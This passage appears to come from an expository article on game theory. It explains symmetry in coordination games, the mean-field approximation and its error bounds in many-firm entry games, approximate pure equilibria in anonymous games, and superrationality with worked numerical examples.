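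Respecting symmetry can also lower the payoffs. In another example from Tewolde and colleagues, two players each pick a colour. If they match, they earn 12 for yellow, blue or green and 10 for red. Otherwise they earn nothing. Nothing distinguishes the first three colours, so players who respect the symmetries must choose them with equal probability. If they avoid red, they match a third of the time and earn 4 on average, so they do best by always choosing red, which earns 10. They could earn 12 if they could agree on one of the other colours.

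Yet players who ignore symmetry may each pick a different equilibrium. If each of the fifty firms picked an equilibrium in which it enters, all fifty would enter and each would lose 59.

### Mean-field approximation

With very many players, researchers often use a *mean-field approximation*, which replaces the distribution of counts with its average. A firm then treats the fraction of rivals that enter as fixed, and we need to solve only for that fraction.

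The approximation usually ignores each player's own effect on the total. In the fifty-firm game, it sets 41 − 100p equal to 0 and gives p = 0.41 instead of the exact 0.398. If all the firms used this probability, an entrant would lose 1.18 on average, and a firm could gain 0.48, about 0.5% of the range of payoffs, by always staying out. With 100 times as many firms, each having a hundredth of the effect on profits, this gain would be 100 times smaller.

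Random variation in the number of entrants causes a second error. If n rivals decide independently, the fraction that enters has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). If any change in this fraction changes the payoff by at most L times as much, the average payoff differs from the mean-field value by at most L/(2√n). For 100 rivals that is 5% of L, and for 10,000 it is 0.5%. Deng and colleagues use a similar bound in their hardness proof. They compare the choices of C randomising players with the average of those players' strategies, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√C.

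In the entry game the second error is zero, because payoffs fall linearly with the number of entrants. If the payoff has a sudden jump, the error can be large however many players there are. Suppose each user of a website gets a payoff of 1 if at most half of the other users are online and 0 otherwise. If each of 100 others is online with probability 0.45, the mean-field payoff is 1, but more than half of them are online 13% of the time. With 1,000 others, this falls to about 0.07%. But if the probability is exactly 1/2, the mean-field payoff is still 1, while the true average is close to 1/2 for any large number of users.

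Liu gives an even smaller example of how the average can mislead. The average number of entrants is one if two rivals each enter with probability 1/2, and also if one always enters and the other never does. A player who earns 1 only when both rivals enter would earn 1/4 on average in the first case and nothing in the second. Using the full distribution of counts avoids this error and takes only about n^2 steps, so there is little reason to use the approximation for a few hundred players with two actions.

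As with sampling, a shared signal can make the estimate wrong. If all the players follow the same weather forecast, adding more players doesn't bring the fraction that enters closer to its average.

In a game where one other player's switch can change a payoff only slightly, players can come close to an equilibrium without randomising. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed in 2007 that every anonymous game has a pure profile in which nobody can gain more than a fixed multiple of s^2 × λ by switching, where s is the number of actions and λ measures how much one other player's switch can affect a payoff. An algorithm can find such a profile in polynomial time. Babichenko later showed that in anonymous games with two actions and n players, players who switch to best replies reach an approximate pure equilibrium in about n log n steps.

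### Superrationality

Under some theories of rational choice, players consider only the profiles in which everyone acts alike. In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter proposed that players who know they are equally rational and in the same position should expect to reach the same decision. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) describes the resulting rule, *superrationality*, under which players in a symmetric game pick the action that gives the highest payoff when everyone chooses it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both suspects stay silent.

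This takes very little computation, because with m actions there are only m profiles to compare, however many players there are. But the chosen profile need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the three-firm entry game, each firm earns 0 if all stay out and −1 if all enter, so superrational firms stay out, although any one of them could earn 3 by entering alone.

If the firms can also choose a shared probability p of entering, each earns p × (3 − 4p) on average. This is highest at p = 3/8, where each earns 9/16, compared with 0 at the mixed equilibrium of p = 3/4. Entering with probability 3/8 isn't a Nash equilibrium either, because a firm that always entered while the others kept to 3/8 would earn 1.5 on average.

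As Fourny explains, Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player chose differently, the others' strategies would stay the same. Superrationality assumes that the others would have made the same change, so a firm can't consider entering alone. Anyone who accepts that assumption has a reason to search only the profiles in which all players act alike. But if the firms are thought to decide independently, restricting the search this way isn't a valid shortcut to an equilibrium, since it would give the wrong answer even for three firms.
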